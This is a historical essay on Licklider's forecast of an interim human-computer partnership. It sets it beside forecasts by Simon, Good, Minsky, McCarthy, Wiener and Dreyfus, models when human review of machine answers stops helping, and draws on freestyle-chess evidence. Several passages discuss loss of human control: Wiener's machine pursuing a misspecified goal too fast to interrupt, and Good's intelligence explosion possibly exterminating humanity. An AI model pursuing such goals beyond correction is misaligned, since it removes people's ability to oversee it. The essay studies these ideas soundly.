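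The two methods have very different consequences for how long people are needed. With named subroutines, the person still decides what happens next, and the computer only fills in the details. With self-organising programs, the computer chooses the steps. Licklider had assigned thinking of procedures to people, so these programs would improve the partnership by taking over part of the person's job. He called their implications "far-reaching" but did not mention that they would reduce the need for people.

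People would still set the goals, but the same task can be a goal in itself or a step toward a broader one. Suppose the scientist with the six speech curves first asks the computer to convert one curve to a different measure of noise. With a better program, he asks it to make all six comparable, and later to find out whether the experiments agree. Eventually he might ask it what determines how well people understand speech. Each request includes the earlier ones as steps, so a program that can carry out the broader request also chooses the narrower ones. Licklider's sentence about people setting goals remains true throughout, but the scientist does less of the thinking at each stage.

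The criterion also becomes harder to apply as the request gets broader. The scientist can see at a glance whether the computer has plotted a curve properly, but if it tells him what determines how well people understand speech, he has to judge reasoning that he did not carry out.

### What might have held the partnership together

Licklider expected the partnership to work mainly because people and computers had different strengths. Some differences were likely to last, because nobody expected people to become much faster or less prone to random error. Others, such as the computer's dependence on a fixed program, came from how engineers built computers in 1960. Licklider welcomed research on programs that would find their own way to a goal, which would reduce that dependence. Since only the computer was changing quickly, the differences could disappear through changes in computers alone.

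Licklider's argument for leaving improbable situations to people depends on how well self-organising programs work. A faster computer is no help in an emergency for which nobody has written a routine, so this job looks more likely than some others to stay with people. But a program that accepted goals might not need a routine for each emergency. If its goal were to keep aircraft from colliding, it could look for a way to do so in circumstances nobody had listed, as a person would.

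The job of handling emergencies would also shrink as people did it, because once an operator has dealt with an emergency, programmers know it can happen and can write a routine for it. New kinds of emergency will keep turning up, especially when the system or its surroundings change, so the job need not disappear. But an operator who steps in only when something extraordinary happens gets little practice and may not be at his best when it does.

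A better reason to expect a long partnership is that people may never run out of new problems. Licklider wrote that a user who can think his problem through in advance does not need a symbiotic association with a computer, so people would stop needing the partnership for work they understood well enough. A scientist might need several hours at the console to find a good way of comparing speech curves, but he could then write the method down and let a batch program compare the next hundred. The partnership would continue only if he had another problem whose form was not yet clear.

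Science has steadily supplied badly stated problems, and Licklider, quoting the mathematician Henri Poincaré, thought finding the right question was often the hard part. A partnership devoted to formulative thinking could therefore last as long as people were better than machines at noticing what to ask. The supply of such problems would not be enough to sustain it, since machines might learn to work on them too.

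Licklider also hoped that the partners would improve together. He told Aspray and Norberg in 1988 that, while directing research at ARPA, he had probably put more time and energy than most of his colleagues into what he called an "intermedium", as distinct from an interface. He meant the skills a user needed and could develop, so that the system would not "leave the situation static". The computer would improve by being reorganised, and the user would learn as he went.

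Licklider's idea of a user who kept learning comes closer than any of his others to explaining how people might remain useful as computers improved. Such a user could give up old tasks and take on new ones, so the division of labour could change many times without the partnership ending. But he would have to learn quickly, because BBN estimated that computers doubled in value for money every two years, and Licklider did not suggest that people could improve nearly that fast. They might not need to, if working with a better computer let them attempt something new. However, Licklider was recalling the idea some 25 years later, and it does not appear in the 1960 paper, where the equipment improves and the person's abilities stay the same.

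### The fig tree and the end date

Licklider's example of symbiosis, the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, is a poor model for a partnership that ends. Figs and their wasps have depended on each other for tens of millions of years, and neither can do without the other. The dictionary definition he quoted does not require an association to last. Biologists call a partnership obligate if the partners need it to survive and facultative if a partner can do without it. The partnership between people and computers was facultative except for the problems that needed both.

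A symbiosis like the fig's lasts because neither partner changes in a way that frees it from the other. Growers who wanted figs have produced such a change from outside the partnership. Many garden varieties ripen their fruit without pollination, and growers multiply them from cuttings, so these trees do not need the insect.

The garden fig fits Licklider's forecast better than the wild one does. Engineers would keep changing the computer until it could think without a human partner, but people would not have changed to match. They would still depend on the computer, probably more than before, so the dependence would become one-sided. The comparison fails in one important respect, because people would be both the insect and the growers. Some of them would decide whether to build a machine that no longer needed the others' help.

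Licklider used a second comparison that fits a temporary partnership better. He wanted people to think with a computer as they do "with a colleague whose competence supplements your own", and he imagined it as another engineer who was also a precise draughtsman, a very fast calculator and a prodigy of memory. Colleagues work together while each has something to add, and it is ordinary for one of them to learn enough to carry on alone. The comparison gives no reason to expect the partnership to last, and it suggests that the partnership would end once one side had nothing left to add.

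### When checking stops helping

Licklider also expected people to judge the computer's contributions. Whether that helps depends on how often the machine is wrong and how well the person can tell. Licklider did not work this out, and the following figures are invented to illustrate it. Suppose a machine answers 2,000 questions, each with one right answer, and a person reviews all the answers. He corrects half of the machine's errors, but he also changes 5 per cent of its right answers to wrong ones, perhaps because he misremembers something or distrusts a surprising result.

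In this example, a person reviews 2,000 of a machine's answers, correcting half of the wrong ones and spoiling 5 per cent of the right ones. If the machine is wrong 20 per cent of the time, the person corrects 200 of its 400 wrong answers and spoils 80 of its 1,600 right ones. That leaves 280 wrong answers, so the review lowers the error rate from 20 to 14 per cent. If a better machine is wrong only 5 per cent of the time, the person corrects 50 of its 100 wrong answers and spoils 95 of its 1,900 right ones. That leaves 145 wrong answers, so the same quality of review raises the error rate from 5 to 7.25 per cent.

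Let *e* be the machine's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the person corrects, and *s* the share of its right answers that the person makes wrong. The error rate after review is *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*s*. Review helps when the person corrects more answers than he makes wrong, so that *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*s*. This happens when *e* is above the break-even point, *s*/(*c* + *s*), which here is 0.05/0.55, or about 9.1 per cent.

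The break-even point depends heavily on the reviewer:

| Share of errors he corrects | Share of right answers he spoils | Break-even machine error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 5 per cent | 20.0 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 5 per cent | 9.1 per cent |
| 80 per cent | 5 per cent | 5.9 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 1 per cent | 2.0 per cent |

In this example, a reviewer gains more by spoiling fewer right answers than by catching more errors. Catching 80 per cent of the errors instead of half lowers the break-even point from 9.1 to 5.9 per cent. Spoiling 1 per cent of the right answers instead of 5 lowers it from 9.1 to 2 per cent. A machine that keeps improving will still pass any of these points unless the reviewer improves along with it or never spoils a right answer.

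He may not notice when that happens. With the better machine he still catches 50 real errors and will remember some of them. He also thinks he corrected the 95 answers he spoiled, and only someone who knew the right answers could tell him otherwise.

The result also depends on which answers he reviews. Suppose the better machine makes most of its mistakes in unusual cases. Of the 2,000 questions, it gets 18 of the 1,800 ordinary ones wrong and 82 of the 200 unusual ones. If the person reviews only the unusual ones, he corrects 41 errors and spoils about 6 right answers. That leaves about 65 wrong answers, compared with 100 without him and 145 when he reviewed everything. This supports Licklider's idea of leaving improbable situations to people, provided somebody can tell which ones they are.

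The break-even point also depends on how much damage each error does. If each error the person catches would have done ten times as much damage as each answer he spoils, the break-even point falls from 9.1 to about 1 per cent. A commander might reasonably go on checking a very accurate machine if its rare mistakes could lose a city.

The calculation assumes that the rates at which the person corrects the machine's errors and spoils its right answers stay the same as the machine improves, but they may change. The errors that remain may be the ones people find hardest to spot, which would raise the break-even point. The person may also come to trust the machine and overrule it less, which would lower both rates, so the break-even point could move either way. Researchers have since tested real teams of people and machines. The calculation does not apply to choosing goals, because there is no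 set of correct answers to check the choice against.

### The missing handover

Licklider expected machine dominance to follow the partnership, but he did not explain how the change would happen or hint at whether it would be gradual or sudden. Machines might take over one task at a time, starting with clerical work and ending with the choice of problems, which would give people time to find other work within the partnership. Or a single program might become good enough to work without people across a whole field, which could leave them no time to adjust.

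Licklider knew from SAGE that engineers could try to hand work over to machines too early, but he proposed no way to tell when machines were ready to work without people.

The omission is a little surprising, because he had studied a similar question for the Air Force. He told Aspray and Norberg that in the mid-1950s he led a committee of six or eight psychologists, engineers and military people on whether a bomber interceptor needed one person or two. The F-86 carried one, and the F-89 and F-94 carried two. The committee reported that the Air Force had nowhere to test its tactics and did not know whether they would work. When the Air Force did run tests, the only hit came from an F-89 that fired 104 rockets, one of which spun out of control and struck the target by accident.

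The committee could at least compare crews of different sizes on the same task, if the Air Force provided somewhere to do it. Someone could similarly compare a partnership with a machine working alone. Licklider mentioned roughly similar laboratory experiments when discussing how operators should arrange themselves around a wall display, but he did not suggest repeating such experiments as computers improved to find out whether the person was still contributing.

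The comparison might be difficult in the cases Licklider cared about most, because he expected the human and computer contributions to blend together in many operations. His example was a decision in which both the person and the computer find relevant precedents, and the computer suggests the course the person already favours. The person adds nothing to that choice, although his agreement may be reassuring. The important measure is how often he is right when the two disagree, which someone would have to record.

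Licklider also left open who would make the decision. The designers might make it when they planned the equipment, the operators by accepting the computer's suggestions without looking at them, or the commander or sponsor because of cost. They would not all want the same thing. An operator might defend a job that no longer helps, and a designer might overrate his own program.

Embarrassment could also affect whether a senior officer let a computer replace him, since it could keep him from using one. After Licklider left the Pentagon, generals and admirals came to try the computer console in Sutherland's office. Licklider told Aspray and Norberg that Sutherland had to move it to a room big enough for only one person, because an admiral with junior officers watching was afraid to move his fingers in case he showed that he did not know what to do.

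Licklider did not ask whether people might keep a role because they wanted one. His closest idea was what he called a "motivational trap", an interactive system so engaging that people would not leave it. He claimed one small success, a teaching program that children would not leave even to go to the bathroom. He wanted the trap to draw people into working with computers, and he did not present it as a way to keep them there after they had stopped being useful.

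Licklider thought a corporation president might take up the partnership as a hobby, and a scientist could keep it up after machines had overtaken him, because he enjoyed the work or wanted to understand the results for himself. A partnership continued by choice would have no set end, but it would no longer produce the main intellectual advances, so the interim Licklider described would be over.

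## What others expected in the same years

Several people around 1960, including Licklider, tried to predict how long computers would need human help. Some artificial intelligence researchers expected machines to match people within about twenty years, while critics doubted that machines would ever think. They all had much the same few programs to judge by, so they disagreed mainly about what those programs proved.

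### Simon's ten-year predictions

In a speech to operations researchers, who apply mathematics to management, in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957, Herbert Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it, and would discover and prove an important new theorem. He also predicted that in the same period a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or qualitative statements. Simon, one of the builders of the General Problem Solver, wrote the speech with Allen Newell, and it was published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958).

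Simon relied on a distinction close to the one Licklider later drew between solving problems already stated and formulative thinking. He called a problem well-structured if people could state it explicitly in numbers and solve it by a known, practical method. An executive drafting a sick-leave policy has an ill-structured problem, because he is searching for words instead of numbers. Simon thought that executives' most important decisions were mostly closer to the ill-structured kind. He claimed that computers had begun to solve such problems with heuristics, and that intuition, insight and learning were "no longer exclusive possessions of humans".

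Licklider gave the heuristic work to people, so if Simon was right, they would soon have no special part in a partnership. The two men relied on similar evidence. Simon admitted that successful examples were "still very few". One program had learned to tell an O from an A, and another, which he had written with Newell and J. C. Shaw, found proofs in formal logic. He thought these contained the elements of a general theory of problem solving. Licklider, who cited work by the same three men, thought such results had only demonstrated the principle.

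The mathematician Richard Bellman attacked the speech in *Letter to the Editor—On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell* (1958), which he opened by advising would-be prophets never to make negative predictions. In their *Letter to the Editor—Reply* (1958), Simon and Newell listed his charges that their predictions were incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist.

Bellman was right about the dates. IBM's Deep Blue did not beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, until 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline, as the economics blog Conversable Economist (2020) notes in *1957: When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived*. The first famous theorem proved with a computer's help was the four-colour theorem, in 1976. That proof fits Licklider's forecast better than Simon's, because Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken devised the argument and the computer worked through the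 many cases it required.

### Comparative advantage

In a 1960 essay on whether machines would manage corporations, Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". The Air Force study group's estimate was also 1980, but Simon's claim is much stronger, because the group expected machines to do only "much" thinking of military significance. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, a study for a grant-making foundation, points out that Simon's prediction reads differently in context, because he expected people to keep working even when machines could do everything.

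His reason was comparative advantage, a principle from the economics of trade. The economist Langlois (2002) explains in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* that under this principle each task goes to whoever is relatively better at it, even if someone else is better at every task.

Suppose a machine can prove 100 theorems or inspect 10 building sites in a day, while a person can prove one theorem or inspect five sites. If five sites need inspecting and the machine does it, the work takes half its day and it proves only 50 theorems. If the person inspects them, the machine can prove 100. The person adds 50 theorems a day to the total, even though the machine is better at both tasks.

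Simon expected people to keep their greatest advantage in jobs that required working flexibly in rough surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment, in services that depended on face-to-face contact, and in some kinds of problem solving that had no set procedure. He expected people to do less of an organisation's daily work and spend more time maintaining the system that did it.

Licklider, by contrast, expected a partnership because people and computers could each do things that the other did badly or not at all, so his argument weakens whenever a computer learns to do a human job. Simon's argument holds even if machines become better at everything, but it is less informative about what the remaining jobs would be like. Somebody who drives a bulldozer because machines are needed to prove theorems has a job but makes no intellectual advances with a computer. In Licklider's terms,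 the interim could be over while everybody was still employed. The maintenance work that Simon expected also resembles the humanly extended machine more than a partnership.

Simon and Licklider partly agreed. Simon thought people in 1960 still had an advantage in using the brain "as a flexible general-purpose problem-solving device", which is close to what Licklider wanted people to contribute. But Simon expected machines to be technically able to do this work too by 1980, while Licklider expected that to take longer.

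Comparative advantage also does not determine pay. In the example, the person saves half a day of the machine's time, so nobody would pay him more than it costs to hire a second machine for half a day. If the price of machines halved every two years, as Licklider's colleagues at BBN estimated for computing power, the most he could earn would fall to about a thousandth of its original level in twenty years. Simon's argument is strongest where capable machines stay expensive, which may be why his examples include rough ground and personal service.

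People easily confuse the two reasons. The Principia Cybernetica Web's *Principle of Comparative Advantage*, which cites Simon's later writing, correctly states that people and machines can both be fully employed regardless of their relative productivity. It then describes people as doing tasks "which can only be done by people". Licklider's partnership depends on such tasks, but Simon's principle holds even if there are none.

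Langlois judged in 2002 that the predictions in Simon's 1960 essay had held up remarkably well, perhaps unlike Simon's better-known ones about artificial intelligence. Langlois added his own economic reason, that it would still make sense to build machines for narrow, well-defined tasks even if technology allowed more general ones.

### Good's intelligence explosion

The British mathematician I. J. Good expected a much more abrupt change. In a lecture at IBM in December 1958, published as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which is about 13 to 30 years, or roughly 1972 to 1989. The guess assumed that somebody would build one within a century, which he thought more likely than not. His range was much narrower than Licklider's, whose longest interim was 50 times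 his shortest.

Good reasoned that designing machines is intellectual work, so people could use a machine that was skilled enough at it to design a better one, which would design a better one still. He called this an "explosion" and thought people would then hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines and no longer need to work. He thought the result could be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, so it was important to give them the aim of serving people.

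Good thought that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was near a critical size, so there would be only a very short transition between having no very good machines and having many exceedingly good ones. That would leave little time for a partnership between people and computers. He favoured work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers because it would lengthen the transition and give people time to adapt. Licklider, by contrast, had left open how the handover to machines would happen.

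Good's lecture also uses the word "symbiosis", but for a partnership between machines. He guessed that efficient thinking machines would combine a general-purpose computer with partly random networks modelled on the brain. The computer would do the parts of thinking that people had fully analysed, and the networks would do the rest, roughly as the conscious and unconscious minds divide the work. Licklider instead gave the unanalysed parts to a person.

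In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good gave a date of 1978 and a cost of about $500 million, which he thought could be ten times too high or too low. He saw the main problem as building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He expected a baby's brain to cost many times more, but a baby Newton's to cost only a small percentage more than that. After that, human scientists "might have to take a back seat". He thought it more likely that machine intelligence had no ceiling. If it did have one, machines would be immensely useful for finding information but uninspired by the standards of gifted people.

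Good came closest to Licklider in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Until somebody built one, he wrote, people and machines in a very close relationship would perhaps perform the best intellectual feats. Some called this relationship "symbiotic", but he preferred "biomechanical". He had heard a similar idea in 1946, when the mathematician M. H. A. Newman suggested to him that a mathematician might use an electronic computer as "rough paper".

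Good's 1965 paper therefore has the same order of events as Licklider's, with a partnership first and machines alone afterwards. Good also explained why the division of labour would gradually disappear. Machines were faster and more accurate and people were more imaginative, but much of the imagination in chess could be reduced to routine, since ideas that take imagination from an amateur are routine for a master. He thought other kinds of thinking were similar. He also expected the partnership to help fund the machines that would replace it, because its feats by about 1980 would probably encourage large grants for further development.

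Good's argument is weakest in the step from a machine that can design a better machine to an intelligence explosion. He called the explosion unquestionable, but each improvement might be harder to find than the last. His dates also changed. In 1965 he thought an ultraintelligent machine would probably be built within the twentieth century, and by 1970, according to Muehlhauser, he expected one around 1994, give or take ten years.

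### Minsky and McCarthy

Marvin Minsky, one of the colleagues Licklider may have wanted to placate in 1960, gave a less precise forecast than Good. Muehlhauser quotes him as saying in 1961 that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". Minsky was then 33 and lived until 2016. In 1967 he was more confident and wrote that within a generation "few compartments of intellect" would remain beyond machines. His evidence was that programs could already play games and learn to play them, do non-numerical mathematics, and deal with ordinary language.

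Minsky probably never made the forecast he is most notorious for. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person would exist in three to eight years. According to the histories that Muehlhauser consulted, Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. The article also called Alan Turing "Ronald", so it is not a reliable source.

John McCarthy, whom Licklider credited with putting time-sharing into practice, gave a range similar to Licklider's. In 1977 he told a reporter that artificial intelligence needed conceptual breakthroughs amounting to "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins coming first. He thought it would take "five to 500 years". In 1960 Licklider had allowed 10 to 500 years for the partnership. Neither man said which part of his range he thought most likely.

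McCarthy may have become cautious only after disappointment. Muehlhauser found no record of the phrase before 1977, and he cites the roboticist Hans Moravec's claim that McCarthy founded his Stanford laboratory in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine in ten years. Licklider gave his equally wide range in 1960, when the field was still too new for such disappointment.

### Engelbart's partnership without an end

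Douglas Engelbart, a California engineer whom Licklider later funded through ARPA, set out his programme in the October 1962 report *Augmenting Human Intellect*. The Air Force Office of Scientific Research, which had supported most of the background work for Licklider's paper, also funded Engelbart's report. Engelbart did not forecast that machines would overtake people, and he gave no date for the end of the arrangement he proposed.

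Engelbart studied a person and his language, tools, methods and training as one system. Augmentation meant improving this system so that the person could understand and solve more complicated problems. To show how much tools matter, he fastened a pencil to a brick and tried to write with it. Writing became slow and clumsy, and he argued that people who had only such pencils would have developed different habits of thought and ways of keeping records.

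Engelbart's main illustration was an architect designing a building at a large screen, making a change, seeing the consequences at once and then changing something else. Engelbart called the architect's computer a "clerk", while Licklider compared the computer to a colleague. A clerk who gets better at his job threatens his employer less than a colleague would, because nobody expects a clerk to make the design decisions. This may be why the question of machine dominance did not arise in Engelbart's scheme.

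But Engelbart left out an end date without arguing that there would be none. He assumed that better computers would make the person more capable, and he did not explain why the person would remain the best part of the system to direct the rest. Licklider noticed that question, which is the main difference between them on this point. Sutherland's objection to the mathematical laboratory also applies to the architect's screen, since a machine that could design buildings alone would make the screen useless.

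### Wiener, Samuel and machines too fast to correct

Norbert Wiener worried about a danger that could come long before machines thought better than people. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science* in May 1960, two months after Licklider's paper, he argued that people may understand a machine well and still be unable to control it because they are too slow. The harm may be done before they see what the machine is doing and object.

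Wiener concluded that if people cannot interrupt a machine once it has started, they had better be sure they have given it the purpose they really want. His example was a machine that learns to fight a war by playing war games. If its designers score the games on points, it will try to win on points, even if the nation does not survive. He also compared intelligent machines to slaves, whose masters want them to be both intelligent and obedient, and argued that complete intelligence and complete obedience are incompatible.

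In Licklider's division of labour, people set the criteria and judge the results. He treated the computer's speed as an advantage because an officer in a battle could get his answer in time. Wiener argued that the same speed can leave no time to judge, which was a serious problem for this division of labour. Licklider would probably have answered that the partnership keeps the person involved at every step instead of letting a program run to the end. That works if the situation can wait for the person, and an air battle might not.

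Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer, replied to Wiener in *Science* that September. Samuel had written a program that learned to play draughts, and Wiener had used such programs as evidence that machines could go beyond their designers. Samuel denied that machines had a will or originality. He argued that a machine's conclusions followed logically from its program and data, so "nothing comes out which has not been put in", apart from the occasional malfunction. On this view people would always set the goals, including after the early years in which Licklider expected them to do so.

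Samuel's reply does not settle much, because people can put something into a machine without knowing what will come out. After eight or ten hours of practice, his program played draughts better than he did, so he could not have worked out its moves in advance. His point that machines have no will does not help with the war game either, because there the machine does exactly what its designers asked. Samuel had a stronger case against the idea that machines would form purposes of their own, but Wiener's argument about speed did not depend on that idea.

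### Doubts that machines would think

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an Israeli logician who had worked on machine translation at MIT, argued in 1960 that fully automatic, high-quality translation was impossible, and not only with the computers of his day. He gave the example of a child who finds his toy box in the pen. A reader knows that "pen" means an enclosure here because toy boxes are bigger than writing pens and smaller than playpens. A machine could not work this out from the grammar. It would need general knowledge of the world, and Bar-Hillel thought it absurd to suppose that anybody could supply it with a whole encyclopedia.

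He recommended that machines and human editors translate together. His reason for this partnership was more specific than Licklider's, since he named the ability the machine lacked and explained why it mattered. If he was right that machines could not acquire the knowledge they lacked, the partnership had no natural end.

The librarian Mortimer Taube went further in a 1961 book on what he called the myth of thinking machines. He argued that Gödel's first incompleteness theorem rules out machine intelligence. The theorem states that any consistent formal system able to express arithmetic contains statements it can neither prove nor disprove. Muehlhauser objects that the brain is intelligent without violating the theorem, so the theorem gives no reason why a machine could not be. Taube also argued that translation requires intuition, which he said computers cannot have. Muehlhauser found little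 support for the claim about computers and stopped reading after four chapters.

Muehlhauser thought much better of the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who wrote *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* for the RAND Corporation in 1965. Dreyfus argued that people do not think by working through lists of possibilities. A good chess player notices that one part of the board looks promising and only then starts counting moves, while the programs of the time had to count from the start. He concluded that the programs' early successes did not mean the rest would follow, just as the alchemists' skill at distilling did not mean they were close to making gold. Dreyfus, too, recommended that people and computers work together.

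Muehlhauser shows that when Dreyfus wrote that a "digital computer" could not do something, he often meant a computer programmed by the methods of the 1960s. On this reading, Dreyfus argued that Simon's approach would not lead to machine dominance, but left open whether another approach could. That is compatible with Licklider's forecast that machines would dominate in the distant future, and with his decision to work on human-computer partnership in the meantime.

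Doubt was also common among people who built and financed computers. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), an internal IBM report of about 1960 strongly opposed broad support for artificial intelligence, although IBM had welcomed McCarthy after the Dartmouth meeting. When Minsky offered bets in 1961 on what an IBM 704 would eventually do, John Pierce, a research director at Bell Laboratories, asked, "Will I live so long?" Claude Shannon, whose chess paper Licklider had cited, placed himself slightly on the optimistic side of centre, but in 1963 he wrote that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came.

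### Where Licklider stood

The table sets out these positions. Several of the end dates are arithmetic from what the forecasters said.

| Who | Year | When people would stop being needed | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell | 1957 | In a "visible future", without a date | Heuristic programs could already solve ill-structured problems |
| Good | 1959 | About 1972 to 1989 | Machines would design better machines |
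| Simon | 1960 | Machines able to do any work by 1980, but people still employed | Comparative advantage |
| Licklider | 1960 | 1975 to 2465, for the main intellectual advances | Machines would outdo most functions of the brain |
| Wiener | 1960 | No date, but people could lose control earlier | Machines act faster than people can correct them |
| Samuel | 1960 | Never, by implication | People supply whatever the machine does |
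| Bar-Hillel | 1960 | Never, for translation of high quality | Machines lack general knowledge |
| Minsky | 1961 | Perhaps within his lifetime | Progress of existing programs |
| Taube | 1961 | Never | Gödel's theorem, and machines' lack of intuition |
| Good | 1962 | 1978 | Machines would design better machines |
| Engelbart | 1962 | No date | Better tools make people more capable |
| Shannon | 1963 | A long way off, if ever | Existing machines scored poorly, and general problems were hard to program |
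| Good | 1965 | Probably by 2000 | Machines would design better machines |
| Dreyfus | 1965 | No date, and not by existing methods | People do not think as the programs did |
| Minsky | 1967 | Within a generation | Progress of existing programs |
| McCarthy | 1977 | 1982 to 2477 | The field needed conceptual breakthroughs |

These are the opinions of people who chose to publish them. The earliest survey Muehlhauser knew of dates from 1972, and the computer scientist Donald Michie reported it in 1973. It covered 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. Asked when computers would show intelligence at the level of a human adult, 27 per cent expected it within 20 years, 32 per cent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent later than that. (The figures total 101 because of rounding.) The middle respondent therefore expected it between 1992 and 2022. The survey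 had no question about how confident they were.

The survey is useful because it includes specialists who were not famous for their forecasts, and they were much less hopeful than Simon or Good. But it came twelve years after Licklider's paper, near the end of the period from 1956 to 1973 that Muehlhauser regards as the peak of excitement about artificial intelligence. Computer scientists in 1960 may have been more optimistic, or may have given the question little thought.

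Muehlhauser quotes Licklider's paper as an example of early forecasts that were more conservative than the famous ones. The description is fair as far as dates are concerned. Good's 1959 lecture put the latest likely date for a useful artificial brain at about 1989, while Licklider thought people working with computers might still be making the main advances centuries later.

Muehlhauser's account is less fair about the outcome, because the passage he quotes leaves out Licklider's concession that machines would eventually dominate thinking. Licklider agreed with Simon, Good and Minsky on this, and he was bolder than Shannon, who was not sure that people would ever face the problem. Bar-Hillel and Taube were even more conservative than Shannon.

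Licklider was not especially cautious about the partnership either, since he allowed only five years to build it. Good was far more optimistic about thinking machines. In 1965, when those five years were up, he wrote that a chess player could already use a computer as rough paper "quite effectively", but that it would work much better if programmers designed for close interaction from the start.

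## Evidence since then on whether people still add to machines

Licklider predicted a long interim in which a person and a computer together would do better than either alone, after which the computer alone would do at least as well as the pair. Testing either prediction requires measuring the person, the computer and the pair on the same task, which researchers seldom do. Chess provides the most complete evidence, because players have tried all three arrangements for decades and every game has a clear result.

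### Chess with a computer partner

Garry Kasparov, in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), recalled how quickly computers had overtaken people at chess. In 1985 he played 32 chess computers at once and beat them all. Deep Blue, which beat him in 1997, examined 200 million possible moves a second. By 2010 a $50 program running on a home computer could beat most grandmasters. He thought matches between champions and machines were interesting only from 1994 to 2004, because the computers were too weak before then and too strong afterwards.

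Kasparov tried a partnership the year after his defeat, reasoning much as Licklider had that people and computers had different strengths. In León, Spain, he played the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov, each with a computer running chess software beside him. The computers worked out the consequences of the moves the players were considering, so the players could stop worrying about blunders and concentrate on strategy. A month earlier Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at fast chess without computers. With computers, they drew 3–3. Kasparov concluded that the machine had cancelled his advantage in calculation. Because both players had computers, the match could not show whether a person with a computer would beat a computer alone.

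A 2005 tournament on the website Playchess came closer to a test. Anyone could enter this "freestyle" event with any combination of people and computers. Teams of people and machines beat even the strongest computers, and Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess, was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop. The winners were two American amateurs using three computers. Kasparov thought their skill in directing the computers to look deeply into particular positions had outweighed the grandmasters' better understanding of chess and the greater computing power of other entrants. The amateurs contributed direction, one of the four things Licklider expected from the person, but little expert knowledge.

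One tournament is a small sample, so the computer scientist Kenneth Regan compared the quality of the moves in many games. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, written soon after August 2013, he used the newly released program Stockfish 4 to judge the play in eight freestyle tournaments from 2005 to 2008. He compared 850 performances by freestyle entrants with 849 by computers playing alone in the same years.

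Regan counted how often each player chose the move that Stockfish preferred, and the teams took 85 of the top 100 places. His other two measures estimated how far each player's moves fell short of the best available, and on these the teams were slightly behind the computers. The computers that did best had played in long matches with two hours for the first 40 moves, while the freestyle teams had 60 to 90 minutes for a game, plus a few seconds per move. The computers' extra time may explain some of the difference. Stockfish's evaluations were also imperfect, because it rarely spent more than 20 seconds on a move.

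When Regan added computer games from the next five years, the teams kept their lead in matching Stockfish's moves and came close to their proportional share of the top places on the other measures. Human partners had therefore made the 2008 programs roughly as good as some much newer ones, but this does not show that a person could have improved the newer programs too.

### When human partners stopped helping

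Players and commentators disagree about when human partners stopped being useful in chess. In a 2014 feature published by the health-services company Optum, Nelson Hernandez, a data analyst on one of the most successful freestyle chess teams, claimed that merging millions of games played by computers with games by strong human players produced something better than any commercial program. If he was right, much of what people contributed by then was a well-chosen database.

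The best first-hand account comes from correspondence chess, in which players may take days over a move and are free to use computers. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), Jon Edwards, who had just won the game's 32nd world championship, described an earlier game in which a respected book recommended castling. The chess programs of the time also recommended it, because it left White a pawn ahead. Edwards saw that the resulting endgame was a draw, since Black could block the dark squares. He moved a rook instead, reached a different endgame and won.

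In 2017 Edwards beat the reigning Russian correspondence chess champion with a new move that he called "human inspired and computer confirmed". A month later the former world champion Viswanathan Anand reached the same position and played something else. Edwards's approach is almost exactly the partnership Licklider described, in which a person proposes an idea and a computer tests it.

Edwards thought this had ended within the previous two years, as programs that evaluate positions with neural networks replaced those that relied on brute-force search. Hans Berliner had won the fifth championship with twelve more wins than losses. Edwards won his with two more, and one of his wins came from a clerical error. Strong tournaments now regularly ended without a single win.

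He thought people's one remaining hope was to build up small advantages very slowly in blocked positions. In the championship final he spent 37 moves getting an opponent to push one pawn to the square he wanted. He believed he could force the pawn forward again, but that would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules allow a draw after 50. He tried another plan and still drew.

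Human partners no longer win games, and so many draws make their contribution hard to measure. They may add nothing, or both sides may play so close to perfectly that no improvement can change the result.

The economist Tyler Cowen put the end of useful human help in chess earlier, writing in *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024), on the blog Marginal Revolution, that pairing people with programs had made no sense for years. He explained that the person's main job had been to choose which program to follow when two disagreed. That choice matters again because strong programs work on quite different principles, but a program now makes it instead of a person.

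Edwards and Cowen may both be right, since a person with days to investigate a position could keep contributing long after a person with an hour no longer could. Counting from León in 1998, the partnership in chess lasted at least ten years, because Regan's teams were still competitive in 2008, and at most about 23, because Edwards saw little left for people to do after about 2021. The 15 years Licklider allowed for using the partnership fall within that range, though he had expected them to start in 1965.

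*Gwern about centaurs*, a December 2018 post by avturchin on the forum LessWrong, summarised the writer Gwern's view that no useful combination of person and machine would last more than ten years, because people would soon be only a liability. Chess partnerships lasted at least about ten years and perhaps twenty. A commenter, norswap, replied that it was wrong to generalise so easily from games with limited options and full information.

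The reply is good, because chess never required some of the work Licklider wanted people to do. The rules set the goal and the criterion for judging success, so nobody has to work out what the problem is. Within about 25 years, machines took over the jobs players did have, such as planning, proposing moves and choosing between programs.

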